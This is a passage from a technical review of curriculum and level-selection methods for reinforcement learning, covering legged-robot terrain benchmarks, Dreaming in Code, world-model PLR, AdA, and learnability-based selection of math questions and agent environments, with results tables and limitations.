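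Regret-based methods were not strongest on the levels where a student does worst, although that is where they should be. On the hardest quarter of Go1's levels at difficulty 0.25, students trained on easy random levels succeeded 60.4% of the time and ACCEL's students 50.1%. The methods that did best on average did not do so at the expense of performance on hard levels. On four of the five robots, every method in the top group for this hardest quarter was also in the top group for all levels at that difficulty.

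### What the benchmark can't settle

Every student used the same PPO algorithm and a network without memory. A student with a camera, or one that could remember its last few steps, might learn much more from difficult terrain, which could change how the methods rank. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended after a billion steps, so longer runs could also change the rankings there.

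The top groups involve 260 comparisons with no correction for multiple comparisons, so chance probably excluded some methods. A poor method can also make the top group if its results vary widely. On W01-TEK, a version of PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged 70.3% and made the top group because its five runs varied so much, while easy random training averaged 90.2% and did not. Being in 13 top groups rather than 11 therefore means little, particularly because the four test sets for each robot used the same trained students. Uniform sampling's absence from all 20 top groups is harder to attribute to chance.

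The researchers did not count the steps of PAIRED's antagonist, so PAIRED used about twice as much simulation as the other methods and still did poorly. Two-way cloning, which had done badly in mazes, gave the best result on Spot's held-out terrain (23.2%, compared with 11.9% for the terrain curriculum) but almost completely failed on Go2. A designer with a new robot would therefore have to test several methods. The terrain curriculum is a sensible first choice because it needs no level scores or buffer.

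### Levels written as programs

Dreaming in Code, a system by Mitsides and colleagues, has a much wider level space than eight terrain parameters allow, because a language model writes each level as a program. They used it in Craftax, where the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through a series of dungeon floors. A program can set the map, the player's starting equipment, some of the rules (such as how much damage enemies do) and the goal.

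Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time, as long as the agent does not yet solve any variant of it a quarter of the time. Among these levels, it favors those with high learnability.
2. The language model reads a description of the level and the agent's success rates. It then describes a new variant and writes the code for it.
3. The system discards programs that don't run.
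4. The agent trains on new and stored levels, and spends a fifth of its steps on the ordinary game.

After 2 billion steps, the researchers tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds. Dreaming in Code had an average return of 48.55 over eight runs. The strongest baseline scored 41.59. It used the same network and learning algorithm but trained on a new random world in every episode, with no curriculum. PLR and sampling for learnability did not beat this baseline. They could select only random seeds, which change the layout of the terrain but not the skills the player has to learn or their order.

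The researchers then removed parts of the system, using five runs for each version.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Starting level for each variant picked at random | 46.44 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model learns nothing about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |
| No curriculum | 41.59 |

Picking the starting levels at random kept about 70% of the gain over the baseline, while letting the language model set only the goal kept less than a fifth. Most of the gain therefore depends on changing the starting conditions and rules. For example, an early level gave the player workstations and extra materials for making iron armor, and a later variant took some of this help away. This is another way of starting with easy levels, but here the language model works out what would be easy for the agent. It needs information about the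 agent to do this, since the gain disappeared without it.

Selecting levels by learnability mattered most late in the game. Agents from the full system defeated a gnome warrior in 14.7% of episodes. With random starting levels this fell to 0.6%, and the baseline agents never defeated one.

These tests measure robustness to new maps in a game whose rules stay the same. PLR and sampling for learnability had no access to the generated programs, so the tests don't compare ways of selecting levels from the same level space. A fair test would let them choose from the same archive. The step budget also leaves out the compute needed to run a language model with 235 billion parameters. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average return was 44.38.

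### Levels inside a learned world model

Dreaming in Code still needs a game engine to run its programs. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) replaced the engine with a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. They trained a separate world model for each of seven Procgen games on a million recorded steps of expert, mediocre and random play in 200 levels. Other networks predicted the rewards and when an episode would end. The agent learned entirely from these predictions.

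A level in this system is a starting point from the recordings plus a number of steps to imagine. Half the time, the system tries a random starting point with a random length of 5 to 22 steps. Otherwise, it replays a stored pair, chosen by a score much like positive value loss.

The table shows average returns over three runs on unseen levels of the real games. Behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had the highest average of the methods that learned directly from the recordings.

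| Game | Behavior cloning | World model, random selection | World model, PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |
| Average | 3.91 | 4.03 | 4.99 |

Training in the world model with random selection was hardly better than imitation. Adding PLR raised the average return by 24%, with gains in every game. This is clearer evidence that selection helps than the Craftax result, because both world-model versions used the same level space. The experiment also tests robustness, since the agents played levels missing from the recordings.

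In CoinRun, PLR began to select much longer episodes after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, so part of its benefit may come from practicing longer sequences rather than from better starting points. Güzel and colleagues could separate these effects by letting PLR select only the starting points while still drawing lengths at random.

Unlike an ordinary simulator, a learned one can also predict a reward wrongly. The agent will then do better than its critic estimated, and PLR may replay that starting point. The gains in the real games suggest that such errors did not dominate here, but they could matter more with a less accurate model or longer episodes.

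### AdA: selecting from billions of tasks

DeepMind had already used level selection on a far larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by its Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent that gets several attempts at an unfamiliar task and improves between them. AdA's network doesn't change during these attempts, so any improvement has to come from its memory.

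The tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional world that AdA sees in first person. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when certain objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a single purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so AdA has to discover them by experiment. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

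Most random tasks in this pool are too hard or too easy to be useful, so the team compared uniform sampling with two ways of selecting tasks. The first, a filter like POET's, runs AdA and a do-nothing policy on each new task and keeps the task only if their scores meet set conditions. The second, robust PLR, estimates regret from AdA's last attempt, because the aim is to find tasks that AdA still can't do well after practice.

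PLR and the filter both did much better than uniform sampling on held-out tasks, and both moved from simpler to more complex tasks during training. PLR also beat the filter, especially when AdA had many attempts. So much of the gain came from leaving out unsuitable tasks, and using estimated regret added to it. The team trained each method once, citing the low variation it had seen between runs.

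AdA's evaluation tests robustness to new rules as well as new layouts, so it is harder than most maze experiments. It also shows the effect of a gap in the level space. Human players could solve a hand-designed task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

### Selecting questions for language models

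Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to train language models on mathematics questions. Learnability suits this setting well because each answer is right or wrong and many training methods already generate several answers to each question. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of questions, has the model answer each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability, p(1−p).

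Their theory extends the earlier calculation for a single choice between two actions. If training takes a small step of size β along the gradient g of expected reward, the reward rises by about β‖g‖². For several common algorithms, and under an assumption about how updates at different points in an answer are correlated,

‖g‖² ≤ K p(1−p),

where K measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers depend on its weights. A question that the model almost always or almost never gets right therefore can't improve it much. But this is only an upper limit, so a question that the model gets right half the time may not help much either.

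The experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K contains grade-school questions, MATH contains competition problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixture.

| Algorithm and training questions | Test accuracy without selection | With selection | Reduction in steps to match the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
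| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Selection lengthened each PPO training step from 220 to 280 seconds, but the method still reached the baseline's best accuracy on MATH in about half the time. VinePPO already generates so many answers that selection made each step only 2.5% longer.

Foster and colleagues mainly found faster learning, with a gain of two or three percentage points in final accuracy. They also report better results on separate collections of college and Olympiad questions, which is some evidence of transfer to new questions, but not to new environments. They found that useful questions became scarcer as the model improved. With VinePPO on GSM8K, where accuracy on the training questions approached 95%, they had to draw eight times as many questions as they needed.

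*Goldilocks RL* (2026) instead trains a second network, the selector, to find useful questions by predicting how much the model's rewards will vary on each one. Predicting the success rate can be misleading. Suppose the selector can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of question, one that the model always solves and one that it never solves. A selector trained to predict success rates would predict one-half for both, which looks ideal, but the model learns nothing from either kind because its rewards on each question never vary. A selector trained to predict the variation would learn to avoid both.

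Neither method gives the model practice on questions it never solves, so, as in mazes, much depends on how far skills carry over from easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. It estimated a model's success rate on each question from 256 answers, then measured the change after reinforcement learning. Success rates rose substantially on test questions that the model had already solved fairly often, but hardly rose on those it had almost never solved, and even fell on some of them. This suggests that skills carried over poorly to the hardest questions, though the experiment did not select training questions by learnability.

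### Selecting environments for agents

Language models that use computers, tools or games need environments rather than single questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats PAIRED's regret and learnability as two signals that serve the same purpose there. It also describes systems that generate tasks automatically, such as ZeroGUI, in which a model proposes tasks from what is on a computer screen, then judges from screenshots whether the agent completed them.

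Automatic judging could distort the choices of a teacher that selects tasks by learnability. If the judge scores a task inconsistently, the agent's measured success rate can stay near one-half, as it would on a level decided by a coin flip. Designers could catch this by having the judge score the same attempt several times.

Zhu and colleagues directly test agents on new environments. Their rule for picking 30 of 200 environments, described earlier, uses neither regret nor learnability. They added a curriculum that starts with text descriptions of the images and gradually removes the descriptions. At each stage, the tasks grow larger once the agent's performance passes a threshold.

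The next table gives results in environments not used in training, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Single-turn figures are success rates, and multi-turn figures are normalized returns.

| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
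| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 at random, with curriculum | 18.7 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 10.3 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 selected, with curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

On multi-turn tasks, training on 30 random environments made both models worse, and adding the curriculum did not fully correct this. Training on selected environments improved both models, and adding the curriculum improved them further. Ordering environments by difficulty was enough for the legged robots but not here, probably because these environments also differ in the abilities they require.

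Avoiding environments whose updates opposed each other seems to have been especially important. Without that part of the selection rule, the 4B model's multi-turn result fell from 12.2 to 6.8, below the original model's. The benefit was limited to interactive environments. On three general tests of reasoning about images, the full method changed both models' scores by at most 1.2 points.
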